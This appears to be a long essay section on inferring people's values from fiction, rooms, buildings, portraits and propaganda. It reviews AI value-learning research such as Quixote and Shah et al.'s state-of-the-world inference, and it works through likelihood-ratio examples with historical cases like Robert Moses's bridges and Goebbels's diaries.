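Quixote's stories avoid the main difficulty of fiction because people wrote them to show how a task is done. Contributors to the robbery collection had to use simple sentences, with one verb each and no pronouns. Such stories contain no irony and no characters like the weeping ferryman. Because the researchers requested them, they are also closer to direct evidence than to anything in the port's archive. Riedl acknowledged in an interview with the radio programme Science Friday that working out a story's morals and values is hard, and said that the project was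 still at a simpler stage. He hoped that machines would eventually infer a society's values from all its books, films and television.

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) objects that stories may not be detailed enough to teach even ordinary tasks such as driving a car.

### From a comic strip to general language models

Riedl, Harrison and two colleagues next used stories written for children rather than for a machine. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian et al., 2019) draws on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that an American children's magazine has printed since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each sentence is already labelled as good or bad behaviour. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and trained language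 models on half of the sentences. The best model labelled 91% of the other half correctly, compared with 82% for 20 human participants.

This is a good result, but the creators of Goofus and Gallant had already separated right from wrong. To test whether the training would carry over to other fiction, Frazier and colleagues used plot events from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for writers, and from summaries of science fiction. The model that did best on the comic strip classified 74% of the *Plotto* events correctly. The reported scores imply that about 74% of those events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done as well. The model had still learned something, because it was right about half the time when it gave the less common label, compared with a quarter by chance. On science fiction, another model classified 73% of events correctly, compared with about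 62% for always giving the more common label.

The labels for these tests also had a weakness, because Frazier and colleagues asked people whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, not whether it was right. They removed *Plotto* events that were overtly racist or misogynistic, and later discarded events on which people disagreed. This is reasonable when building a guide for a present-day machine, but a historian studying the 1920s would want to keep the offensive plots, because the handbook's author expected writers to be able to use them.

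*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used a model of this kind to influence an agent's choices. The agent received one reward for completing its task and a separate one for behaving acceptably. This improves on Quixote, which rewarded both together, but it still depends on what the model learned from its stories.

General language models have since largely replaced both the plot graph and the comic-strip classifier. They have learned from a great deal of fiction and criticism, and they can read a whole story before judging one sentence. In *Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction*, Dubourg, Thouzeau and colleagues (2025) used language models to score how far the characters, events and settings of more than 65,000 works depart from reality. They checked that the scores differed between genres as expected. The departures grew over time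 and were greatest in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so a machine that read stories as factual reports would be misled more by recent ones.

Recognising that a story has a dragon in it is easier than telling what its author thought of revenge. Dubourg and colleagues could check their scores against genres, because everyone agrees that fantasy is less realistic than a war film. No comparable check exists for an author's sympathies, but a researcher could ask a model questions like the one about the ferryman's tears for stories whose authors explained their intentions in letters, then compare its answers with the letters, provided the model had not been trained on them.

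### Love in literary history

The largest attempt to follow one value through fiction concerns romantic love. In *The Cultural Evolution of Love in Literary History*, Nicolas Baumard and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia summaries to build a database of literary fiction from 19 regions and 77 historical periods, covering 3,800 years. Because cultures use different words for love, and some avoid speaking of it openly, they looked for plot elements such as love at first sight, tragic separation and suicide for love. Love was more prominent in fiction from periods of greater economic development.

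In *Why is our love for love growing?* (2022), an interview published by his university, the ENS in Paris, Baumard argued that prosperity caused the growth of romantic literature. He pointed to the heavy plough, which made European regions with suitable soil richer than others. Those regions also came to produce more romantic literature. Since literature cannot alter the soil, he concluded that economic development must be responsible.

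The plough rules out the possibility that love stories made regions rich, but prosperity could have changed who read books without changing what anyone valued. Suppose 60% of the stories that merchants' families choose are about love, compared with 20% of those that knights choose. If merchants' families grow from a tenth of all readers to half, the share of love stories rises from 24% to 40%, even though no family's tastes have changed. Baumard acknowledges that the upper classes wrote most early fiction for one another, and that men often wrote it for men. In *Love and economic development*, Bille (2022) mentions another explanation from earlier research, that ideas of love spread from one culture to another.

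Martins and Baumard made a closer test with 847 English plays from 1550 to 1800. They counted words for tenderness and for passion near the word "love", and subtracted one score from the other. Plays leaned slightly further towards tenderness when people were richer or lived longer. The correlations were 0.08 with national income per person, 0.13 with wages and 0.14 with life expectancy, so each accounts for 2% or less of the variation between plays. Changes in income and wages tended to come before changes in the plays, as the theory predicts. Based on the theory, the researchers also expected fewer births when love was prominent, but they found more. The result went the expected way only when they divided births by marriages, a measure they had not planned to use.

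The better evidence that people's standards changed comes from outside fiction. Martins and Baumard report that before the 1760s, fewer than 10% of French couples seeking an annulment argued that a marriage needs emotional attachment to be fully valid. By the 1770s, more than 40% did. These couples were saying what they hoped a court would accept, so the figures show a change in the public standard but don't measure private feeling.

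Research on China shows how much findings about values in fiction can depend on the summaries used. Zhong, Thouzeau and Baumard (2025), in *Literary Fiction Indicates Early Modernization in China Prior to Western Influence*, counted words connected with love and eight other values in summaries of 3,496 works. Words connected with love became more common in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when China was growing richer, and less common in the late nineteenth. For the 334 works where they could compare the summary with the full text, the correlation for love was 0.53. Old authors often only hinted at love, with phrases such as "wind and moon", where a modern summariser writes "love". Zhong and colleagues argue that this bias would shift the whole curve without changing its shape, but that is true only if modern readers misread every century to the same degree.

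They also dropped their measures of authority, caring and fairness, because the trends since 1978 did not match surveys and other research on Chinese values. This was a sensible precaution, and they had announced their tests in advance. But the method failed for three values in the one period where they could check it, and the measures they kept passed only for recent decades.

Adaptations offer a neater comparison because the basic story stays the same while the audience changes. *The evolution of romantic love in Chinese fiction* (Zhong, Thouzeau and Baumard, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same works, found that adaptations contained more love than the originals, and that the increase was larger when the adapters lived in richer times. However, many of these adaptations were films or television series, and turning a book into a film adds love regardless of wealth. The link with wealth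 was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the change of medium.

Together, these studies make it fairly likely that love became more prominent in fiction when societies grew richer. They are much weaker evidence that the average person came to value love more.

### Signs of a bad reading

How often fiction depicts something, whether love or murder, does not show whether people approved of it. Martins and Baumard note that a count of love words does not show whether a play treats love favourably. Authors often write about what is rare or forbidden because readers find it interesting. A simple check is whether the conclusion would be the same if every character in the story condemned the act. If it would, the conclusion rests on frequency alone.

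It is just as easy to mistake a villain's view for the author's. Frazier and colleagues' models judged each sentence without the ones around it, which works for a comic strip where Goofus is always wrong. In the revenge tale, such a model would classify the neighbours' toast as praise for the killing, without accounting for the ferryman's tears. A better system would record who is speaking, then compare the speech with the narrator's attitude and with what the author wrote outside fiction. A villain's punishment at the end is weaker evidence, because the genre or the censor may have required it. Careful readers can still disagree about where an author stands. Satan takes evil as his good in *Paradise Lost*, and few readers think this was Milton's creed, but William Blake believed Milton was on the devil's side without knowing it.

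Satire is harder to recognise, because the narrator may argue throughout for something the author detests. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift's narrator recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food, and calculates the profits. He dismisses other remedies, including buying Irish goods, which Swift himself had urged in a pamphlet nine years earlier. A reader who knows that pamphlet can tell which remedy Swift took seriously. A machine with only the *Proposal* would have to infer the satire from how monstrous the plan is, and it could do that only if it already knew what Swift's readers thought of eating children.

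Even an author's contemporaries can mistake satire for sincerity. In 1702 Daniel Defoe, a Protestant outside the Church of England, published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, in which he posed as a zealot demanding savage punishment for Protestants like himself. Some zealots took the pamphlet as sincere and praised it, and when the truth came out the authorities put Defoe in the pillory. The praise is good evidence of what the pamphlet's admirers wanted, even though the pamphlet itself is no evidence that Defoe wanted to persecute anybody.

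## Inferring values from objects, rooms and buildings

Anyone who wants to learn people's values from their rooms and belongings first has to work out what those people probably did, because a room shows only the results of their actions, whereas a ledger lists the actions themselves.

### Preferences in the state of a room

People usually arrange the places they live in to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method of inferring preferences that relies on this fact. In its main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact, although Alice has been walking about the room for some time. Most of the routes she could have taken would have broken the vase, so she was probably avoiding it because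 she wants it whole. The robot can't tell whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

The method is best suited to wishes people forget to state, especially about what to leave alone. A programmer could instead penalise the robot for changing anything, but the robot would then avoid changes people want.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

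1. Describe the room by features, such as the number of broken vases, and posit a reward function that gives each feature a weight.
2. Work out how a person with that reward function would probably act, using a version of the noisy-choice formula for sequences of actions.
3. Go through every sequence of actions that could have led to the present state, and add up their probabilities.
4. Adjust the weights so that this total rises, and repeat until it stops rising.

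The total in step 3 is the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis:

probability of the present state, given a reward function = sum of the probabilities of all pasts that end in that state

To adjust the weights, the algorithm treats each possible past as if someone had observed it. It calculates how ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would change the weights in response, then averages these changes, counting more probable pasts more heavily. If the current weights imply that Alice enjoys breaking vases, few of the pasts they predict will end with an intact vase, so the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases.

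### How much an intact vase shows

An invented example gives an idea of the strength of such evidence. Suppose an indifferent person breaks a vase with probability 0.1 at each step, and a person who cares about it never does. After 20 steps, the probability that the vase has survived an indifferent person is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

An intact vase then favours care over indifference by 1 / 0.12, or about 8 to 1. After a single step, the vase would survive with probability 0.9 even if nobody cared about it, so the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1. A visitor who does not know how long the family has lived there cannot tell which ratio to use.

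The visitor also needs to know what the family could have done. If the vase stands in a locked cabinet and nobody has the key, even an indifferent family will not break it, so the ratio is 1.

Finally, the visitor needs to know what the place contained at the start. Suppose the family started with eight vases and swept up any that broke. An indifferent family would still have at least one vase after 20 steps with probability 0.65. If the visitor knows only that some vase has survived, the ratio falls to about 1.5, which is another example of survival bias.

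Even with all this information, the calculation can only show whether Alice cares about keeping the vase intact or is indifferent. She may love the vase, or she may fear that her landlord will charge her if it breaks. Either would explain why it is intact, so a visitor would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether she took the vase with her when she moved.

### Tests in small worlds

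Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulated rooms laid out as small grids, with an imaginary Alice. They compared it with a robot that only followed its instructions and two that avoided change. One tried to keep every feature as it had found it, and the other avoided making any situation harder to reach.

Only the robot that simply followed instructions broke the vase. The researchers then added a toy train that ran round a track. The robot that tried to keep every feature the same broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in one place. Shah and colleagues' algorithm put no weight on the train's position, since the train would move regardless of what Alice wanted.

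The algorithm could also infer a task without instructions. In one world, a basket held two apples and there were apple trees nearby. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and the robot went on picking them, which none of the other robots did.

Another world had a train that needed batteries. One of the two spare batteries was gone and the train was running. The algorithm correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also wrongly inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because using a battery and getting rid of one leave almost the same state in that world. The robot still delivered the remaining battery to the train, so the mistake did no harm there, though it might in a house where somebody was saving batteries for the winter.

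The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route. She would not have broken it whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then considered pasts in which she had set out from the other side of the room, where a careless person would have hit the vase. In the apple world, however, the same uncertainty weakened the inference, because the basket might have held apples before Alice arrived.

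The robot remained unsure what Alice wanted when it underestimated how long she had been acting. When it overestimated the time, it still learned what to leave alone but could misjudge what to do. For example, if it saw that she had picked only two apples and assumed she had been acting for 100 steps, it could conclude that she didn't care much about apples. An archaeologist who overestimates how long a workshop was in use could likewise wrongly conclude that its owner was idle.

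These tests show that the reasoning works when its assumptions hold. The researchers gave the robot the right list of features and an exact account of how the world works. They also point out that a place may suit people even if nobody arranged it. People want oxygen in the air, but the algorithm would not learn this from the atmosphere, because people did not put the oxygen there.

Shah's dissertation on the same method, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, describes a "status quo bias". Because the method assumes that people have already arranged things as they like, it tends to rate the present state as the best one. A machine that learned from the port town's houses in this way would try to keep every kitchen in the cellar. To correct this, Shah proposes using the inferred reward as a prior, which the machine revises as it interacts with the person.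 Russell would use the written record in the same way, but neither approach lets a machine revise its prior by interacting with people who are dead.

### Working backwards from a single moment

An algorithm can list every possible past only in a tiny world, so Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, trained neural networks to simulate backwards. Given a state, the networks predict which action led to it and what the previous state was. After several steps back, the program simulates forwards from the state it has reached, using its current estimate of the person's reward, and compares the two simulations. If the vase is whole in the backward simulation and broken in the forward one, the program lowers the reward for broken vases. The program also learns its own features, which the earlier researchers had to write by hand.

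The researchers tried this on simulated bodies that obey the laws of physics, including a two-legged "cheetah". They trained one program in the usual way to perform a skill, took single moments from its performance, and tested whether the new method could recover the skill from them. The method learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well from one moment of balancing, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. Jumping was harder, because one moment in mid-air does not determine the whole jump. The method needed 50 moments to match the original jump closely.

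Lindner and colleagues found that simulating the past did not always produce better running than a much simpler method, which just tries to keep the body in states similar to those it was shown. With ten moments to learn from, the two methods scored about the same at running forwards (6,917 and 6,245), while the program trained on the true reward scored 13,236. At running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,829 and the full method 7,917. But the simpler method scored 3 out of 1,000 at balancing a pendulum, where the full method scored 335, and it could not imitate the balancing cheetah at all.

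Rooms are harder to learn from than these bodies. The data for each moment included the speed of every joint, which helped to show that the cheetah was balancing and not halfway through a somersault. A room that everybody has left gives no such information. Lindner and colleagues also mention a man, Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess is poor evidence of how tidy he would like the room to be.

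Their method also assumes that one person produced the state, but most places are the work of several people whose wishes conflict. In the merchant's house, the cook may have wanted her pans by the window and the merchant may have wanted them out of sight. If the pans hang on a dark wall near the window, that is a compromise neither of them would have chosen, and a program that looks for a single reward function will wrongly infer that one person wanted them there.

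### How people read traces

People make inferences like this all the time. On an unattended reception desk, a chewed pencil suggests nerves, a half-finished crossword suggests a quiet morning, and a phone suggests that its owner will soon be back. Psychologists have tested whether people, like the algorithms, make these inferences by reconstructing what happened.

Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (2022), showed 40 American adults 23 plans of a simple room. Each plan had up to three doors, three marked corners and a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which door the person who left the crumbs had used and which corner that person was heading for. The researchers compared the answers with a model that covers every route from each door to each corner, gives efficient routes a higher probability, and keeps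 only those that pass through the crumbs.

The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the participants' average answers. Its predictions were uncertain in the same cases as the participants' answers. A statistical rule based on the distances from the crumbs to the doors and corners had a correlation of only 0.49. When 40 other people drew the route they thought the person had taken, their drawings resembled the model's routes, and the doors and corners in the drawings predicted the first group's answers.

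In a third experiment the room had two piles of crumbs, and participants judged whether one person or two had been there. Their judgments had a lower correlation with the model's, at 0.76, and with only 15 plans it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.91. People had most trouble when they had to compare one person's possible routes with two people's, which is discouraging for anyone trying to draw inferences from a house where several people lived.

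These correlations measure how well people agree with the model, not how often they are right, because nobody had really walked through the rooms. The task was also much easier than reading a real room, because participants were told that the person went directly to one of three corners and never had to think of the goal themselves. Even knowing which corner someone chose is only weak evidence of what they value. A visitor to the merchant's house might correctly infer from the worn floorboards that the merchant often stood at the street window, and still not know whether he was watching for customers or for his daughter.

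Some actions leave no trace. Lopez-Brau and colleagues give the example of a cup turned upside down over its contents. Someone who lifts a cup covering rice will probably scatter some grains, but could lift and replace a cup covering a few large stones without leaving any sign. They cite research suggesting that even young children understand the difference. Archaeologists face the same problem after thousands of years of decay.

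### Hawkes's ladder

In 1954 the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked four kinds of inference from objects by difficulty. He thought it was easy to infer how people made things, fairly easy to infer how they got their food, harder to infer how they organised their communities, and hardest to infer their religious and spiritual life. He concluded that "the more specifically human are men's activities, the harder they are to infer".

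An observation model helps explain the ranking. Only a few ways of striking a flint produce a particular pattern of scars, so the scars strongly favour those techniques over others. But people might bury a man with his axe because they thought he would need it after death, because the axe was unlucky, or because nobody else was entitled to own it. If all three beliefs make the burial equally likely, the burial does not favour any of them over the others.

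Later archaeologists called this ranking the "ladder of inference", and many attacked it. Evans (1998), in *Historicism, chronology and straw men*, argues that most of them misread it. The ranking takes up half a page of a 14-page paper, and Evans shows that Hawkes meant it only for periods with no written history to draw on, essentially the Old Stone Age. For later periods Hawkes was willing to use texts to interpret objects. He thought, for example, that Homer and *Beowulf* could help to explain the single graves of Bronze Age Europe, which he read as the burials of fathers who bore arms and headed small kinship groups. Critics such as Ian Hodder, who studied later prehistory, replied that it is often easier to understand a culture's symbols and religion by looking at the whole culture than by working up from the lower rungs, but if Evans is right, Hawkes need not have disagreed.

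M. A. Smith, a colleague of Hawkes, was more pessimistic. *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology* recounts her 1955 argument that no logical link connects a society's remains with its social life. She imagined a perfect excavation of a village in the Trobriand Islands, whose people the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski had described in detail. The excavators would find the houses and tools but could never recover the society that Malinowski knew. Smith therefore advised archaeologists not to go beyond what they could verify.

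Smith was asking for proof, which a likelihood ratio does not require, but her argument is still a good warning about traces that have several possible causes. For example, some archaeologists treat ochre, a red or yellow pigment, as a sign of ritual, but people may also have used it as camouflage, insect repellent or glue. To tell ritual from glue, an archaeologist needs evidence that would differ between the two uses, such as where the ochre lies on an object.

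Decay also makes it harder to infer values from objects. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) examined nearly complete records of the objects used by three recent African forager groups. These people are as capable of art and ritual as anyone else, yet they would leave little lasting evidence of either. Tools for processing materials and preparing food were the most likely to have parts that survive. An archaeologist who looked only at the surviving objects might conclude that the groups cared about little except food.

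Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who prize ornaments leave a durable one at 10% of their camps, and that people who do not prize them leave none. One camp without ornaments then favours indifference by only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. Twenty such camps would favour it by about 8 to 1. But if these people made all their ornaments from feathers, they would leave no durable ones, and twenty camps without ornaments would be no better evidence than one. Before counting camps, an archaeologist has to find out what the ornaments were likely to be made of.

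*Beyond the binary* (2025), a reply to Stibbard-Hawkes, welcomes the data but questions some of the conclusions. It recommends estimating probabilities from several lines of evidence instead of sorting peoples into modern and premodern. For ornaments, a second line of evidence might be the kind of wear that boring holes in shell leaves on a stone tool.

### The merchant's front room

The merchant's house has its largest room on the street side and its kitchen in the cellar. The obvious inference, that people in the port valued entertaining visitors more than cooking, could be wrong in at least four ways.

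The layout of the house may be an accident. Perhaps a fire destroyed an upstairs kitchen and the family cooked in the cellar, meaning to rebuild, but they never did. Earlier plans or scorched beams might reveal this. Even then, the family stayed, which is weak evidence that they could tolerate a cellar kitchen.

The kitchen may instead have been put in the cellar to save work. If the only well was there, a kitchen upstairs would have meant carrying every bucket up a flight of steps. Comparing the house with others where an upstairs kitchen did not require this work, such as those with a well in the yard, would test this explanation. If their kitchens are also in the cellar, the well does not explain the choice.

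Fashion is harder to rule out. Suppose a local builder put a large front room into nearly every house he sold in that decade. Merchants would have one whether they loved company or dreaded it. The room would then be evidence of what the builder thought would sell, and perhaps of what the first few buyers wanted. If an owner divided his front room into two bedrooms, that would be better evidence of his own values, because he paid to depart from the fashion.

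Finally, the merchant's wish may have been his alone. He paid for the house, but the cook had to work in it. To learn what she cared about, a visitor could look for things she was free to change, such as a shelf added at her height or a stool beside the only window.

Repairs and alterations are often better evidence of values than the original design. A builder decides on a room's design once, perhaps out of habit, but people who mend the same chair four times have decided each time to keep it. Even so, they may have been unable to afford another.

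### Robert Moses's bridges

The best-known claim that a structure embodies somebody's values is about the bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. In a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that Robert Moses, the official who built the parkways, had deliberately made some two hundred of these bridges too low for buses. This, he wrote, made it hard for poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, to reach Jones Beach, a public beach Moses had also created. Winner concluded that Moses had used the bridges to build a social inequality into the landscape.

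Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. Joerges (1999) reports in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that Caro based it on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, said that Moses told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, said that he had noticed how low a bridge looked, then stopped at the next and measured it with his arm. Koppelman witnessed only the height of the bridges, so Shapiro was the only witness to the order.

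Joerges calls the story counterfactual. American parkways did not allow buses, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them off, and buses could reach the beaches by other roads. This is a strong objection to Winner's claim about what the bridges did, but a weaker one to the claim about what Moses wanted. A law is easier to change than a bridge, so an official who wanted to exclude buses permanently might have built low bridges as well. In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, Joerges denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account of Moses.

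The ban on buses weakens the bridges as evidence, because it gave any builder a reason to save money by building them low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder who wanted to exclude bus passengers would build low bridges with probability 0.9, and one who didn't would build them with probability 0.7. Low bridges would then be only about 1.3 times as likely if the builder wanted to exclude bus passengers.

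A comparison with other parkways is more useful, since their builders could save money in the same way. Campanella (2017), in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, compared 20 of the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found that Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. Suppose a builder who wanted to exclude bus passengers would produce such a difference with probability 0.6, and any other builder with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which would raise a reader's probability that Moses wanted to exclude bus passengers from 50% to 75%.

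That leaves considerable doubt, because Moses may have had a tighter budget or flatter land. Caro also reports that Moses blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach for the same reason, and railway and planning records might confirm this without relying on anyone's memory. If they did, they would be better evidence of his motive than more measurements of bridges.

The number of people who repeat the story adds no evidence that it is true. Joerges found 151 journal citations of Winner's essay and the book that reprinted it, and the details changed as writers copied one another. In one version, Moses was an architect and his parkways were the only roads to the beach.

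A harmful effect does not show that anybody intended it. Joerges repeats the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of an automatic door closer that makes life difficult for small children, old people and anyone carrying parcels. The person who installed it probably just wanted to keep out the cold. If Moses did intend to exclude people, the bridges are evidence about him and perhaps the engineers who went along with it, but hardly about the drivers, most of whom probably never thought about the bridges' height.

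### Trustworthy faces in portraits

Portraits raise the same difficulties, and fashion is the most serious. In a 2020 study in *Nature Communications*, Lou Safra, Nicolas Baumard and two colleagues used paintings to trace the history of social trust. They wrote a program to score how trustworthy a face looks from features such as a smile or the position of the eyebrows. They applied it to portraits in London's National Portrait Gallery and to a larger collection from across Western Europe. Scores rose between 1500 and 2000, and the rise was associated with higher living standards. The researchers suggested that people had come to trust one another more, and so cared more about looking trustworthy.

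The study caused an outcry. Critics accused it of reviving physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging people's character from their faces. Rory Spanton and Olivia Guest made this case in a 2022 comment, *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, and also criticised the study's methods. Safra and colleagues maintained that they had measured how trustworthy the faces looked and had made no claim about whether the sitters deserved trust.

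That distinction addresses part of the criticism, but it does not show that the scores reflect anybody's values. The program learned from the judgements of people alive today. A viewer in 1550 might have thought that a smiling nobleman looked foolish or drunk. If so, a sitter who wanted to seem trustworthy would have kept a straight face, and the program would have given him a lower score.

Even if viewers had always read faces the same way, a change in fashion could produce the whole trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all sitters care a great deal about trust in both 1600 and 1800. In 1600, 10% of those sitters have themselves painted smiling, compared with 5% of the others. By 1800 smiles are in fashion, and the figures are 40% and 20%. The share of smiling portraits has risen from 7.5% to 30%, although the share of sitters who care about trust has not changed. In both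 years, those who care about trust are twice as likely to be painted smiling, so a smile is some evidence about one sitter compared with others of the same date, but not evidence of a change between the dates.

The association with living standards, like the one between wealth and love stories, may reflect a change in who was buying rather than a change in values. Shopkeepers who could newly afford a portrait may have wanted to look friendlier than generals did. The length of a sitting may also affect the pose, because a smile is hard to hold for long. The National Portrait Gallery collects pictures of eminent people, so its collection partly reflects what later curators thought was worth keeping.

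A better test would compare portraits of the same person made in the same years for different viewers. If the port's merchants looked stern in the guildhall and friendly in the miniatures they gave their daughters, the difference could not come from changing fashions or from who could afford a painter. It would be evidence of how they wanted each audience to see them.

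## What propaganda and other deliberate falsehoods reveal

Propaganda is communication designed to persuade an audience to believe or do something that serves the person or organisation behind it. Its content may be true or false. Paul Linebarger, an American specialist in psychological warfare, wrote that "it is the purpose that makes it propaganda" (quoted in Terrazas, 2021, *Propanal*). Propagandists deliberately fit their work to its audience.

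A lie is poor evidence for what it asserts, but telling it is a choice. The liar picked it over other lies, and over the truth, because they expected it to work on particular people. An observer can learn from this choice as from any other, after working out what the liar was trying to do and what else they could have said.

### Three inferences from one message

Suppose a regime seizes grain from farmers and puts up posters in the towns promising that the grain will feed hungry children. An observer might want to know whether the grain went to children, what the regime wants, and what the regime thinks the townspeople care about.

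The poster is almost no evidence of whether its claim is true. A regime sending the grain to its army would have at least as much reason to print the poster as one feeding children. Warehouse records would be much better evidence.

The poster shows that the regime wanted townspeople to accept the seizure, but not that it cares about children. Suppose a regime that cares about children would choose this framing with probability 0.5. An indifferent regime would find the framing just as useful, so it would also choose it with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which means the poster doesn't change the odds that the regime cares about children.

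The poster is better evidence about the townspeople. Suppose the regime would choose this framing with probability 0.5 if the townspeople prize children's welfare and 0.1 if they do not. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises an observer's probability that they prize it from 50% to about 83%.

Those figures hold only if the regime always judges correctly what the townspeople care about. If it is wrong one time in five, the probability that it uses this framing becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 if they prize children's welfare, and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 if they do not. The ratio falls to 2.3, and the observer ends up 70% confident that the townspeople prize children's welfare.

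Soviet broadcasts praising peace are a real example of evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1. Western governments wanted to know whether Soviet leaders were trying to avoid a world war, but the CIA's *Inferences Based on Soviet Propaganda* (1951) concluded that the constant praise of peace fitted both leaders who were planning a war and leaders who were trying to avoid one. Leaders planning a war would want listeners to blame the West for it, and so would leaders who feared a Western attack. The broadcasts did show that Moscow expected its listeners to want peace.

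### What a message asks for and what it appeals to

The sponsor of a message asks people to do something they are not doing enough of, and supports the request by appealing to something they already want. This is why the savings poster in the port town is evidence that citizens were not keen savers, while the grain poster is evidence that townspeople care about children. If the savings poster showed a child in a school cap, the ministry probably thought that parents cared about schooling but were not putting money aside for it.

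Propagandists' own advice supports this. The 1951 CIA report held that propaganda can only release or direct emotional energy that listeners already have, and that trying to give them fundamentally new wants is a waste of time. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944), a pamphlet for American soldiers, made the same point about sellers of patent medicine, who rely on people's existing desire for health. In the pamphlet's account of how Hitler and his associates named the National Socialist German Workers' Party, each word had a special significance for certain groups, and "National" and "Socialist" belonged to causes much older than Hitler. The name is good evidence that the party's leaders thought those causes were popular, but much weaker evidence that they meant to serve them.

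Some appeals are too general to reveal much. The CIA report advised propagandists who know little about their listeners to appeal to nearly universal desires, such as peace and economic welfare. It found that Soviet broadcasts used these appeals almost everywhere and seldom adapted them to a particular country. If Soviet broadcasters would have praised peace to Indian listeners too, their praise of it in French is weak evidence of what distinguishes the French.

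The absence of an appeal is also hard to interpret. Soviet broadcasts rarely mentioned individual freedom, and the report attributed this to the Soviet Union's vulnerability on that subject, not to indifference among listeners.

The best evidence comes from a sponsor who has to justify one policy to several audiences. Suppose a regime seizes grain, then tells townspeople that it will feed children and tells villagers that it came from hoarders who had cheated their neighbours. The policy is the same, so the difference probably reflects what the regime thinks each group cares about. It may also reflect what each group could check, since villagers know whose grain the soldiers took.

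### A model of the strategic speaker

*Strategic Information Transmission*, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), sets out economists' standard model of a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. The speaker knows something the listener does not and can say anything without penalty. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. Each knows what the other wants.

Suppose a governor knows how short of food his province is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the capital knows only that every level is equally likely. The capital wants to send relief equal to the shortage, but the governor always wants 0.1 more. If the capital believed exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each. The capital would learn to subtract 0.1, he would add more, and the capital could soon learn nothing from exact figures.

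A rough report can still be honest when the governor has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose he reports a "mild" shortage when the true level is below 0.3 and a "severe" one when it is above. The capital responds with the average for the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A governor whose shortage is 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. He honestly reports a mild shortage, because calling it severe would bring a response of 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is.

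With a difference of 0.1, at most two such messages can be credible. With a difference of 0.05, up to three can be, and with 0.25 or more, none can, so the capital should ignore whatever he says. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that when lying carries no direct penalty, a message can convey less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

The regime wants townspeople to accept the seizure wherever the grain is going, so the model implies that the regime's promise reveals nothing about where it went. But taken literally, the model also implies that townspeople would ignore the poster. The regime would then gain nothing by mentioning children instead of soldiers, and an observer could learn nothing from that choice.

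To infer the audience's values, an observer therefore has to assume that the regime expected at least some people to believe the poster, or to welcome an excuse for going along with the seizure. This assumption is often reasonable, because real listeners are less suspicious than those in the model, but it fails for some of the most conspicuous propaganda.

### How well a propagandist knows his audience

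A propagandist's appeals reveal what he thinks an audience wants, so it matters how he came to think so. In *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda*, Doob (1950) examined nearly 6,800 pages of a diary that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, apparently dictated in 1942 and 1943. Doob, a psychologist who had worked on American wartime propaganda, counted a principle as Goebbels's only if at least six scattered passages implied it.

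Goebbels thought propaganda had to start from information about public opinion. He received secret police reports on what Germans were saying, and heard from officials, soldiers and civilians. But his staff gathered and analyzed little of this information systematically, and he distrusted surveys. He preferred his mother's opinion, because he thought she knew ordinary people's feelings better than most experts. He also took an angry Soviet reply to one of his articles as proof that the article was working. His appeals to Germans are therefore fair evidence of what Germans cared about, but his appeals to foreigners are probably weaker evidence of what foreigners cared about.

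Some of Goebbels's propaganda consisted of real actions. To show friendship for Finland, the German government invited a group of sick Finnish children for a holiday to restore their health. A machine that gave more weight to actions than words would count this expense as evidence that the government cared about sick children. It is better evidence that Goebbels expected the holiday to touch Finns, and perhaps Germans.

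He also sometimes kept quiet about things he badly wanted. When Germany's enemies quarrelled among themselves, he usually told his staff not to mention it, because German interest might have embarrassed them into making up. A program that measured what the Nazis cared about by counting how often they mentioned it would have missed his interest in these quarrels.

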